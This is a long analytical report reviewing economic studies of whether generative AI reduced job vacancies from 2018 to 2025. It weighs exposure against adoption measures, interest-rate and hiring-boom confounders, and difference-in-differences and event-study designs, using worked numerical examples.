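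The result may not hold for later years. According to ITIF, an American think tank, a follow-up by Babina and co-authors covering 2018 to 2024 found that a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over six years. If AI now raises output per worker, sales can grow faster than employment.

### How exposure and adoption can point in opposite directions

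Both results can be true of the same economy. Suppose there are 200 phone companies, half of them highly exposed to AI because they employ many customer service agents. In each half, 50 companies are expanding and would advertise 40% more jobs if AI didn't exist, while the other 50 would advertise as many as before. Using AI lowers a company's vacancy growth by 10 percentage points. Expanding companies are keener to try it, so 40 of them use it in the exposed half and 20 in the less exposed half. Among the companies that aren't expanding, 20 in the exposed half use it and none in the less exposed half do.

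| Group | Companies | Share expanding anyway | Share using AI | Average change in vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 100 | 50% | 60% | +14% |
| Less exposed | 100 | 50% | 20% | +18% |
| Using AI | 80 | 75% | 100% | +20% |
| Not using AI | 120 | 33% | 0% | +13% |

Suppose AI has reduced vacancies at every company that uses it. Comparing companies by their exposure to AI gives a gap of −4 points, which has the right sign but is too small, because many exposed companies don't use AI and some unexposed companies do. Comparing them by adoption gives a gap of about +7 points, because most of the companies using AI were expanding anyway.

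Dividing the −4 by the 40-point difference in AI use gives −10, the true effect. Acemoglu and colleagues do a similar calculation for workplaces of the same firm and find that 10% more AI hiring goes with 3% less non-AI hiring. The method works only if expansion is equally common in both halves and exposure affects hiring only through AI use. If office-heavy companies were struggling for some other reason, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include the resulting fall in hiring.

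They find a positive link when they simply relate the growth of a workplace's AI vacancies to the growth of its other vacancies. Mason, Chen and Evans (2024), in *AI Adoption and Firm Demand for Workers and Skills*, likewise found that vacancies grew faster at Australian firms that had adopted AI, even after controls for size, location and industry. Such controls can't remove the difference between an expanding firm and a stagnant one of the same size, location and industry. The link also appears when researchers measure adoption by spending. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that employment grew by about 10% at the US firms that spent most on AI and did not change significantly at those that spent little.

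AI may also both reduce and increase demand for labour within one firm. Hampole and colleagues found that demand for highly exposed occupations fell relative to others, but productivity gains led firms to employ more people in all occupations, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Comparing occupations would therefore show substitution, even though total employment at the same firms hardly changed.

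### Little change in the number of vacancies since ChatGPT

Liu and Webber, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for a fall in Lightcast vacancies between September 2023 and November 2025. They measured AI adoption by the share of businesses in each of 72 industries that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey and, separately, by the share of a firm's earlier vacancies that listed AI skills. They checked whether vacancies changed 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later.

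In industries where AI use rose by ten percentage points more than in others, vacancies were about 3% higher after one month, the same after six and 5% higher after twelve. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and the six-month estimate is compatible with a fall of about 4%, so the industry results can't rule out a modest loss of jobs.

The estimates for individual firms are far more precise, since they cover a million firms. When a firm's AI share rose by ten percentage points, it advertised 0.8% more jobs a month later, but there was no increase a year later. Liu and Webber treat this as no effect, and they don't claim that AI caused the brief rise. A brief rise would also appear if firms in a burst of hiring advertised for AI specialists and other workers at the same time. Firm fixed effects would not remove this pattern, because they only account for a firm's usual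 level of hiring.

Their measure also misses firms that use AI without advertising for AI skills. They analyse the logarithm of vacancies, which leaves out months when a firm advertised nothing, and the average firm contributes only about seven of the 27 months. They got similar results with the plain number of vacancies, but they don't specify whether months without vacancies then counted as zeros. If AI led a firm to stop advertising for a while, their analysis could miss this.

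*Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), by Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu of Georgia State University, compares firms by their exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. It uses 77.8 million LinkUp vacancies from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025, and counts each firm in each country separately, giving 37,395 units. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, the chance that an exposed firm in an advanced economy advertised any job in a given quarter fell by more than ten percentage points. The cuts were sharpest in the occupations that AI could most easily replace. Later, exposed firms also shifted their remaining vacancies away from routine work and towards communication and judgement.

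LinkUp nonetheless sums up the paper as showing that firms changed what they hired for more than how much they hired. That can be true even if fewer exposed firms advertise. Suppose 80 of 100 exposed firms advertise 15 jobs each in a quarter, making 1,200 vacancies. If ten of those 80 firms, or one in eight, stop advertising and the other 70 advertise 17 jobs each, the total falls only slightly, to 1,190.

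This would also explain why Liu and Webber found no fall in total vacancies while some workers had a harder time. They say that hiring in some occupations may have offset losses in others. In that case, AI would be replacing routine work, and the savings or growth would be paying for other jobs. But the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from anything else that affected exposed firms after 2022. It also starts in 2021, during a hiring boom.

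LinkUp calls the paper independent confirmation of its own charts, though both use the same data. LinkUp's US count of customer service vacancies fell from nearly 150,000 in early 2022 to between 100,000 and 115,000. Vacancies for "forward-deployed engineers", who fit AI into a client's business, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000. That increase equals roughly a tenth of the customer service vacancies lost, and few customer service agents could do the new job.

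### When a contract date decides who adopts

Assigning AI to firms at random would be the best way to separate its effect from that of a firm's own growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses something close to random assignment. It studies 5,414 large firms that already stored their software code on GitHub when the platform began selling companies its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

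Raymond and Dillon began with a simple comparison of firms that adopted Copilot and other firms, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other firms, the adopters' technical hiring fell by 10%, but their technical workforce grew by 7%. The adopters had hired heavily in the 2021 boom, so their hiring had further to fall, while the people they hired then still counted in their workforce. A researcher using vacancies and one using payrolls could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about AI, and both would have mistaken effects of the boom for effects of AI.

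To get round this, they used the dates of the firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub. A review makes it easier for a large company to buy new software because it already brings together the lawyers, security staff and budget holders involved. GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to how fast a firm was growing. A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had their review.

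It also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Scaling the estimate up to firms that adopted because of the review gives a 29% cut, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. Technical vacancies also fell, and they stayed open as long as before, so firms weren't merely struggling to fill posts. Firms did not lay off more people, and their technical workforce didn't measurably shrink. The lost hires were mostly for junior jobs with a lot of coding.

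Two checks support the design. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had none on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. Firms with early reviews were somewhat larger, but allowing firms of different sizes to follow different trends didn't change the result.

This is the clearest case so far of AI use causing employers to advertise less. In the task model, it means that any extra software these firms wanted did not make up for the work Copilot took over, at least within a year. Babina and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, perhaps partly because the firms they studied hired specialists to create products, whereas these firms bought a tool that speeds up existing work. The estimate covers one tool at large firms, and programmers they did not hire may have found work elsewhere. It also leaves much of the slump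 in technical hiring unexplained, since firms that never bought Copilot cut their hiring too, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall after 2022 to wider economic conditions.

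## What else moved vacancies between 2018 and 2023?

The economic conditions that Raymond and Dillon blame for much of the fall in technical hiring swung sharply between 2018 and 2023. Most of the swings affected office and professional jobs, which score high on AI exposure, more than other jobs. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of US job openings with the target interest rate in *Open Market Operations*, published by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed).

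| Month | Job openings | Unemployed people per opening | Fed's target interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 7.0 million | 0.8 | 1.50–1.75% |
| April 2020 | 4.6 million | 5.0 | 0–0.25% |
| January 2021 | 7.2 million | 1.4 | 0–0.25% |
| March 2022 | 12.2 million | 0.5 | 0.25–0.50% |
| November 2022 | 10.7 million | 0.6 | 3.75–4.00% |
| December 2023 | 8.9 million | 0.7 | 5.25–5.50% |

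Vacancies also changed before the pandemic. The Fed raised rates four times in 2018 and cut them three times in 2019, and openings fell by 10.5% between December 2018 and December 2019.

### The collapse of 2020 and the boom that followed

Openings fell by about a third between February and April 2020. People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home. Brookings' *Remote work wanted?* found that employment in jobs suited to home working held up fairly well, but vacancies for them fell more than vacancies for other jobs. Neither higher turnover in the other jobs nor shifts between sectors explained the difference. Campello, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2024), in *Corporate Hiring Under COVID-19*, found that firms cut hiring most for high-skill positions, and that firms short of finance cut it furthest. Employers can probably delay hiring an analyst for longer than they can delay hiring a cashier.

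*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) reports that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations also fell more than those in other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

The recovery favoured office work too. Openings in professional and business services reached a record 1.5 million in December 2020, while those in arts, entertainment and recreation were down 68% from a year earlier. By March 2022 there were two openings for every unemployed American. Total openings were about 74% above their level just before the pandemic, and technology vacancies on Indeed had more than doubled, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025).

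### Higher interest rates and the technology slump

On 17 March 2022 the Fed began a series of 11 rate rises that ended in July 2023. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and they matter most for work that brings in money years later. Suppose the phone company is considering hiring programmers to build an app that will earn it $1 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1%, that income is worth about $951,000 today. At 6% it is worth about $747,000, so the company can justify spending a fifth less on programmers. The rate matters much less for a customer service agent whose calls bring in money this month. Higher rates could therefore explain a fall in vacancies for programmers better than one for customer service agents, who also score high on AI exposure.

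Technology hiring began falling well before ChatGPT was released. Fortune (2022) reported that software developer vacancies on Indeed fell by nearly 30% between December 2021 and October 2022, and that vacancies in human resources, marketing and mathematics fell by over 25%. In July 2023, Indeed Hiring Lab found that software vacancies were 60% lower than a year earlier and banking and finance vacancies were 45% lower, compared with 17% for all vacancies.

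Nearly half of the net fall in technology vacancies between their peak and July 2025 came before ChatGPT's release. Total job openings followed a similar path. In the official counts, 45% of their fall between March 2022 and December 2023 had happened by 30 November 2022, the day of the release.

Differences between cities also suggest that the wider economy affected technology vacancies. In early 2025, technology vacancies were 28% below their pre-pandemic level in Austin and 51% below it in Boston. Other vacancies were up 11% in Austin and down 8% in Boston, and Indeed Hiring Lab found the same pattern across most large cities. After late 2023, technology vacancies stopped falling relative to vacancies in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI were steadily replacing programmers, the gap would probably have kept growing, although Indeed's researchers add that AI may be preventing a rebound.

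### Remote work

Many jobs that language models can help with can also be done from home, because they involve handling text and data on a computer. *Nine Raters, One Index*, a study of UK vacancies from 2017 to 2026, found a correlation of 0.82 between an occupation's AI exposure and its suitability for remote work, which means that suitability for remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure between occupations. Any change in employers' attitude to remote work after the pandemic would therefore look much like an effect of AI.

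SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, points to the shift to remote work, which can slow learning on the job and so make it less worthwhile to hire young people. Remote work could also change the number of vacancies counted without changing demand for workers. If the phone company advertises one remote post separately in ten cities, Lightcast may count ten vacancies, because its software doesn't match copies across locations. If the company then moves the job back to the office, Lightcast will count only one.

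### Taking the economy out of the comparison

Researchers usually try to remove such shocks with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in exposed occupations' vacancies and subtract the change in other occupations' vacancies:

estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)

A shock that hits both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction. The result measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, a condition called parallel trends. Researchers cannot check this directly because they cannot observe 2023 without ChatGPT.

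A made-up example shows what happens when the condition fails. Vacancies in both groups start at 100 in 2019.

| | 2019 | March 2022 | November 2022 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 150 | 130 | 110 |
| Other occupations | 100 | 120 | 114 | 105 |
| Gap relative to November 2022, in percentage points | −11 | +10 | 0 | −7 |

From March 2022, exposed vacancies fell by 27% and others by 12.5%, a gap of about −14 points. From 2019 to the same end month, exposed vacancies rose by 10% and others by 5%, a gap of +5 points. A researcher using the same data would therefore report substitution or growth depending on the starting date.

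Both baselines have drawbacks. Using March 2022 means taking the peak of a boom as the normal level of vacancies, while using 2019 means assuming that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown only as fast as other occupations. If they had been growing faster for years, that assumption would hide a real loss.

An event study doesn't settle on a single before and after. It estimates the gap in every period relative to one reference period, usually with this regression:

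log(vacancies~ot~) = *a*~o~ + *b*~t~ + Σ~k~ *β*~k~ × (exposed~o~ × period~k~) + *e*~ot~

Here *a* is the fixed effect for occupation *o*, *b* is the fixed effect for month *t*, and *e* is the error. "Exposed" is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for others, and "period" is 1 in period *k* and 0 otherwise. Each *β* is the gap in its period, like the last row of the table but in logs.

If the gaps before ChatGPT are all close to zero, parallel trends become more believable, although another shock could still coincide with its release. In the example, the earlier gaps are far from zero. The gap moved against exposed occupations by 10 points in the eight months before the release and by 7 points in the 13 months after it. A researcher who reported only the −7 would attribute to ChatGPT a decline that began before its release and was faster then.

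In the late 2010s, UK employers advertised relatively more vacancies in occupations more exposed to AI, but that difference disappeared during the pandemic. Relative vacancies in these occupations were therefore already changing before the fall after 2022 reported in *Nine Raters, One Index*, and the study does not attribute that fall to generative AI.

### Could interest rates explain the decline?

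Iscenko and Curto Millet make the fullest case that rising interest rates could have reduced vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI. They used 238 million Lightcast vacancies from September 2019 to August 2025 and grouped occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in that fifth were in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

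They also argue that companies couldn't have replaced staff so quickly. OpenAI did not let businesses build ChatGPT's technology into their own software until March 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6% of American firms with at least 250 employees reported in a Census Bureau survey that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

A hiring freeze can also make AI appear to displace young workers in particular. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups stay the same size, since younger colleagues age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior vacancies in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits a general freeze.

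Both work for Google, which sells AI, but others can easily check the timing of the peak. That timing shows that something other than ChatGPT started the decline. It doesn't rule out a later role for AI, since a fall can begin for one reason and continue for another.

The best reply is *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who had earlier used payroll records to argue that AI was reducing the employment of young workers in exposed jobs. They used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates and found that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive and barely exposed to AI. They then split occupations at the median sensitivity. In both halves, the most exposed occupations lost young workers faster than the average occupation.

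The estimates come from a 2020 article by Zens, Böck and Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same article for the opposite point, that higher interest rates hit workers in easily automated jobs harder. The two readings may be compatible, because the jobs that looked easy to automate in 2020 are not the ones that chatbots do best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates use broader occupational groups than the AI scores and don't separate young workers from old. The estimates also predate the steepest rate rises in four decades, which ended an unusual boom in technology hiring.

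*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) offers some evidence against the reply. In its data, the gap in unemployment risk between more and less exposed workers narrowed as interest rates rose, to the disadvantage of the more exposed. Once the model included interest rates, adding terms for exposed workers after ChatGPT's release raised the share of variation it explained by less than 0.1 percentage points. That small increase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a modest effect on some occupations in the last part of the data would explain little of the total variation. Interest rates were also high throughout that part, so the model may attribute some of AI's effect to them. The paper doesn't treat its estimate for interest rates as causal.

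Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, after controlling for everything that changes a firm's total employment from month to month, the loss of young workers in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. For vacancies from 2018 to 2023, this concession matters more than the dispute over interest rates. Employers can cut vacancies before employment falls, so AI may have had some effect on vacancies in late 2023, but these results give little confidence that it did.

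### When employers can afford to be choosy

Economic swings also change the skills that employers ask for. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) uses 36.2 million Burning Glass vacancies from 2007, 2010 and 2012, the years around the Great Recession. The share requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, then fell as the labour market recovered. For each extra percentage point that a state's unemployment rate rose, the share of vacancies requiring a degree rose by an extra 0.64 points and the share requiring at least four years' experience by an extra 0.84 points. Within the same job title at the same employer in the same state, the increases were about 0.5 points each, so a changing mix of employers doesn't explain them.

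Because high unemployment might coincide with other changes, such as new technology, Modestino and colleagues looked for extra jobseekers who had arrived for an unrelated reason. As American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan, 200,000 to 300,000 more veterans joined the labour force each year. Job requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. This held even when the team assigned veterans to their state of birth, so that veterans moving to places with good jobs couldn't drive the result. Overall, the growth in unemployment explained 18% to 25% of the rise in requirements from 2007 to 2010.

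Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn also found that employers raised their requirements where the recession was worse, but they doubt that plentiful applicants were the reason. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* summarises their evidence that requirements stayed high after local economies recovered, and that the firms that raised them most also invested more in capital. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession pushed firms to reorganise around new technology and more skilled workers. Plentiful applicants explain at most a quarter of the rise in the other study, so both mechanisms could have contributed. If Hershbein and Kahn are right, the downturn in technology after 2022 may itself have encouraged firms to adopt AI, and the downturn and AI would not be fully separate explanations for falling vacancies.

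Either mechanism can look like complementarity. Suppose the phone company used to get 50 applicants for each agent's post and now gets 200. It starts asking for resilience and problem solving because it can find people who have them. If it bought a chatbot in the same year, its vacancies will show demand for human skills rising as it adopts AI, even though the chatbot didn't cause the rise. Pay would help to distinguish this from complementarity, since an employer with 200 applicants has no reason to raise it.

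A surplus of job seekers can't explain much growth in skill requirements across the US economy between 2018 and 2023, because there were slightly fewer unemployed people per opening at the end of 2023 than just before the pandemic, but it might in technology. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) found that, among technology vacancies that stated an experience requirement, the share asking for at least five years rose from 37% in mid-2022 to 42% in mid-2025. In other occupations, the share fell from 16% to 11%.

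The rise in technology began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and well after vacancies had started to fall, so Indeed's researchers think AI could be responsible. But jobseekers build up after vacancies fall, which would produce the same delay. Technology workers sent about the same share of their applications to technology jobs in 2025 as in 2022, while the number of technology vacancies more than halved, so each vacancy probably attracted more applicants.

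### Thirteen months with generative AI

Only 13 of the 72 months from January 2018 to December 2023 (18%) followed ChatGPT's release. If generative AI had cut vacancies by 10% in each of those 13 months, average vacancies over the whole period would be only 1.8% lower. If the effect had grown steadily from zero in the first month to 10% in the last, the average would be about 0.9% lower. A study that uses yearly data has only one year, 2023, in which an effect could appear.

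The AI of those months was also much less capable than today's. ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered companies privacy and security assurances, was on sale for only the last four months of 2023. Early chatbots mostly answered one request at a time and often made things up, so a customer service agent at the phone company would have had to paste in each customer's message and check the reply. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, so vacancies from 2023 can't show how employers respond to them.

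The Federal Reserve's target rate was at least 3.75% throughout the 13 months with generative AI, but never above 2.5% from 2018 until the summer of 2022. The data therefore include no month with both generative AI and low interest rates, so a comparison over time alone cannot separate the effect of AI from that of higher rates. The Fed began cutting rates in September 2024 and had reached 3.50–3.75% by December 2025. Studies that include those years can check whether vacancies in exposed occupations recovered as borrowing became cheaper.

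## Did vacancies fall in the occupations most exposed to generative AI?

Vacancies in exposed occupations did not catch up with those in other occupations after the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates. New York Fed economists report in Liberty Street Economics that the gap between more and less exposed occupations stopped growing after 2023, but not that it closed. Liu et al. and Dodini and Smith both estimate that it kept widening into 2025. Borrowing still cost more in 2025 than at any time between 2018 and the summer of 2022, so the rate cuts are only a weak test of whether interest rates caused the gap.

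All three teams used Lightcast's vacancy data and found a decline in the occupations they classed as exposed or replaceable. They disagree about when it began, which matters because AI can't have caused a decline that started before employers could use it.

### Five ways to compare occupations

Liu and colleagues compared occupations that were about equally exposed but differed in how likely employers were to replace workers with AI. Customer service agents and judges both work mostly with language, but only the agents are likely to lose work to a chatbot.

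*Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Yu and Wang, 2025) lists among its data the IMF index that Pizzinelli and colleagues built from working conditions, such as how much responsibility a worker has. The substitution score is probably that index reversed, because the package contains a separate check for each of what look like the index's components.

After ChatGPT's release, vacancies in occupations with above-median substitution scores were 6% lower relative to other occupations in the first year and 18% lower in the third, though the data cover only about half of the third year. The average reduction over the whole period was 12%.

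Dodini and Smith scored occupations by what people use Claude for and compared each occupation only with others in the same industry. For each additional ten percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, Texas vacancies were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by early 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole country, so the choice of Texas doesn't explain why the Dallas and New York economists disagree.

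The New York economists also use a score from Anthropic. In Liberty Street Economics, they class occupations that score at least 0.2 as highly exposed and track the gap between these and all other occupations in each quarter from 2018 to 2025. They measure the gap relative to the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. They don't limit the comparison to jobs in the same industry.

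Cerina and colleagues made the narrowest comparison, setting the most exposed quarter of occupations against the rest within the same metropolitan area, industry and month. They found that vacancies fell by 8.6% after the release. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people already use AI, rather than in those where it could in theory help.

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, had ChatGPT rate whether generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. They also gave each occupation an augmentation score, which is high when AI can do some of its tasks but the others still need a person. In vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, demand for the occupations most prone to automation fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for those most prone to augmentation rose by 20%. These figures come from SUFE Academic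 Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), which reprints a Harvard Business School article about the research.

The table compares the five designs. A dash means that the published summary of the study does not include the detail.

| | Liu and colleagues | Liberty Street Economics | Dodini and Smith | Cerina and colleagues | Zakerinia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Likelihood that AI replaces the worker | Anthropic's, from use of Claude | Anthropic's, from use of Claude | Based on AI use | ChatGPT's ratings of tasks |
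| Comparison | Above and below the median, at similar exposure | Scores of 0.2 or more and the rest | Ten points' difference, same industry | Top quarter and the rest, same city, industry and month | Automation-prone and augmentation-prone occupations, separately |
| Weights | Probably weighted, with an unweighted check | Vacancies in 2019 | – | – | – |
| Baseline | 2018 to ChatGPT's release | Third quarter of 2022 | Before ChatGPT's release | 2016 to ChatGPT's release | 2019 to ChatGPT's release |
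| Earlier trends | No significant difference | Gap opened before 2022 | – | Junior–senior gap opened in 2021–22 | – |
| Estimate for end of 2023 | −6% (first-year average) | Chart only | −5% | – | – |
| Later or overall estimate | −12% on average, −18% in third year | Gap stable after 2023 | About −8% by early 2025 | −8.6% on average | −13% and +20% |

The percentages are on different scales. The columns for Liu et al. and Cerina et al. show gaps between two groups, while Dodini and Smith's figure is the change for each ten points of exposure.

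### When the gap opened

The New York economists report in Liberty Street Economics that the gap opened before 2022 and that its trend did not clearly change when ChatGPT was released. They conclude that AI may have contributed to weaker hiring but was not the main cause.

According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, the only earlier AI tool likely to have contributed to the gap was GitHub's Copilot, which became publicly available in June 2022. Copilot can't explain why office, legal and engineering workers also faced a rising risk of unemployment from early 2022. Employers might have cut back because they expected AI to improve. But in an experiment that the paper cites, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to expect more automation of white-collar work without changing their hiring plans.

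Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant difference in trends before the release. Both results can be right if the early gap came from a swing in office hiring as a whole. The New York economists compare mostly office jobs with mostly other jobs, so their estimates would include the full swing. Liu and colleagues compare equally exposed jobs with each other, so most of it should cancel out. This explanation is an inference from the two designs. Another possibility is that Liu and colleagues' estimates are too noisy to detect a modest early drift.

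Even an undetected drift would not fully explain what Liu and colleagues found. If replaceable occupations had been losing the same percentage of their vacancies every year since 2018, the loss would have to be about 2% a year to produce a 6% gap between the average before the release and the first year after it. The gap in the third year would then be just under 10%, but they found 18%. The decline must have sped up after the release, either because more employers were using AI or because something else was reducing vacancies in replaceable occupations in particular.

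The New York economists also think a gap that stays the same size after 2023 is at odds with AI gradually displacing workers. That reasoning is weaker for vacancies than it would be for employment, because a constant gap in vacancies can accompany years of growing job losses. Suppose the phone company's call centre has 1,000 agents, 30% of whom leave each year, and it permanently cuts the number of posts it advertises each year from 300 to 276. Vacancies stay 8% lower, but the workforce shrinks to 976 after one year, 959 after two and 947 after three, and eventually levels off at 920.

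The constant gap is still hard to explain if AI caused it. AI improved a lot between 2023 and 2025 and many more companies began to use it, so employers who had already cut vacancies because of AI should have cut them further.

### Comparing jobs within an industry

The studies may disagree partly because only some of them compare jobs across industries. Suppose technology companies advertise 80 exposed jobs and 20 others, while shops advertise 20 exposed jobs and 80 others. Higher interest rates lead the technology companies to cut their job advertisements of both kinds by 30%, while the shops change nothing. Exposed vacancies fall from 100 to 76 and other vacancies from 100 to 94. The gap is 18 percentage points, although no employer has treated exposed jobs differently.

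If vacancies fell only because certain industries slumped, comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same industry would show no gap. The New York economists did not make this comparison, so some of the early decline they found could reflect the boom and slump in technology and finance. Dodini and Smith did, as did Cerina and colleagues, and both studies still found falls of about 8%. A slump confined to certain industries therefore can't be the whole explanation.

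Dodini and Smith's method doesn't remove the effect of a slump confined to certain occupations, however. Banks, retailers and hospitals all employ programmers, and if they all hired too many in 2021, programmer vacancies would later fall relative to other vacancies in every industry. Software and web development are among the most exposed occupations on Dodini and Smith's score, and occupations at the extremes have the most influence in a regression that uses the whole range of scores. Dodini and Smith don't report an estimate without computing jobs, nor do they discuss whether the gap within industries was already growing before ChatGPT. Checking for earlier growth would do most to settle the dispute, because the New York economists found an early gap with a similar score.

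Cerina and colleagues found that the fall in vacancies follows AI use more closely than AI's potential. One would expect this if AI were replacing people, because it can do so only where it is used. But the finding has the same weakness, because programmers make up a large share of the people who use chatbots at work, as Yin and Ogut showed for Claude. A score based on use may partly measure how much an occupation resembles programming, which had its own slump.

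The result can also depend on how occupations are weighted. Suppose vacancies for customer service agents fall by 10% from 90,000, and vacancies for proofreaders fall by 40% from 1,000. If both occupations count equally, the average fall is 25%. If each counts in proportion to its vacancies, it is just over 10%. The New York economists weight occupations by their 2019 vacancies, so their result mainly describes large occupations, and the hiring boom of 2021 can't change how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues seem to have run their event study both with and without weights, judging by the file names in their package. The package also lists versions without controls, versions with other exposure scores, and a placebo test.

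Not every study finds a fall. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues used the full range of occupations' exposure scores, instead of splitting occupations into two groups, and found no statistically significant response of vacancies or layoffs to the spread of generative AI. This result doesn't rule out a modest decline, but it adds to the doubt about whether the falls other teams found would hold under a different method.

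### Is 5% by the end of 2023 believable?

A relative fall of 5% by the end of 2023 is large for a technology that few companies had adopted. In the Census Bureau survey that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, fewer than 6% of large American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. If the share was also below 6% among all employers, and only those using AI changed their hiring, a 5% fall would have required them to cut vacancies in the more exposed occupations by more than 80% relative to the rest, which hardly any employer did.

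In the survey that Dodini and Smith cite, by contrast, 40% of Texas firms said in May 2024 that they used AI. If adoption was already that high a few months earlier, the firms using AI would have needed to cut the same vacancies by only about 12%. That is plausible, since Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% at the firms that adopted it because of a contract review.

The two surveys probably differ so much because they asked different questions. A company whose staff write emails with ChatGPT might report that it uses AI, but not that it uses AI to produce goods or services. The Dallas estimate for 2023 is therefore plausible only if fairly casual use of AI was enough to make employers advertise fewer jobs.

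Dodini and Smith also followed Texas firms that advertised throughout the period, and scored each firm's exposure by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT. The more exposed firms advertised 5% to 6% fewer jobs by the middle of 2024 and 8% to 9% fewer by early 2026. The fall across occupations was therefore not mainly due to exposed firms closing or new firms starting with fewer staff. Exposed firms also shifted their remaining vacancies towards jobs that AI can't automate. If a firm's earlier vacancies were 10% more automatable, the share of automatable tasks in its later vacancies was two percentage points lower, a drop of nearly half relative to the average.

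Dodini and Smith measured exposure to AI, whereas Liu and Webber measured adoption and found no fall in vacancies at firms and industries that used more of it. Growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

Dodini and Smith calculate from their estimates that generative AI reduced total Texas vacancies by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. A rough check gives a similar answer. If two percentage points is nearly half the average share of a vacancy's tasks that AI can automate, that average is about 4%. At 8% fewer vacancies for every ten-point increase in this share, the total reduction is about 3%.

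Comparing occupations shows how far vacancies in exposed jobs fell behind those in unexposed ones. Turning that gap into a total number of vacancies lost to AI requires assuming that AI did not affect the unexposed jobs, which the data can't test. If a phone company uses AI to save money on customer-service agents and spends the savings on hiring more technicians, vacancies for technicians rise, the gap widens, and the calculation counts the technicians' gain as a further loss for agents.

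The 4% average also suggests that the two Federal Reserve banks may have used different versions of Anthropic's score. Occupations average 8% on the measure Anthropic published in March 2026, which gives half credit to tasks in which people use Claude only as an assistant. Dodini and Smith describe their score as the share of tasks that AI can automate. If it leaves out assistance, it should measure substitution more cleanly than the New York score, and a ten-point difference on it would mean much more.

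### Fewer agents or more judges?

Liu and colleagues went furthest towards separating jobs that AI could replace from jobs that are only exposed to it, but their 12% is still a difference between two groups. The gap would be the same if vacancies for agents fell by 12% while those for judges stayed level, or if vacancies for agents stayed level while those for judges rose by 14%. Judges and doctors score low on this kind of substitution measure because their responsibilities protect them from replacement. If hospitals were recruiting more doctors because of an ageing population, the gap would widen even if AI had no effect.

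Liu and colleagues' largest estimates, losses of 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services, raise a similar doubt. Their files include results by industry, so these figures probably describe industries rather than occupations. In American statistics, the administrative and support services industry includes call centres, where chatbots could well have replaced people. It also includes agencies that supply temporary staff, and employers tend to cut temporary staff early when business slows.

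Zakerinia and colleagues estimated the gains and losses in vacancies separately, because a study of exposure alone can miss both. Suppose automation-prone and augmentation-prone occupations start with equal numbers of vacancies. If vacancies fall 13% in the first group and rise 20% in the second, the total rises only 3.5%, and a researcher who treated all these occupations as exposed would report almost no change. Some of the studies that find no effect of AI may be averaging gains and losses in this way, though the papers do not show that they are.

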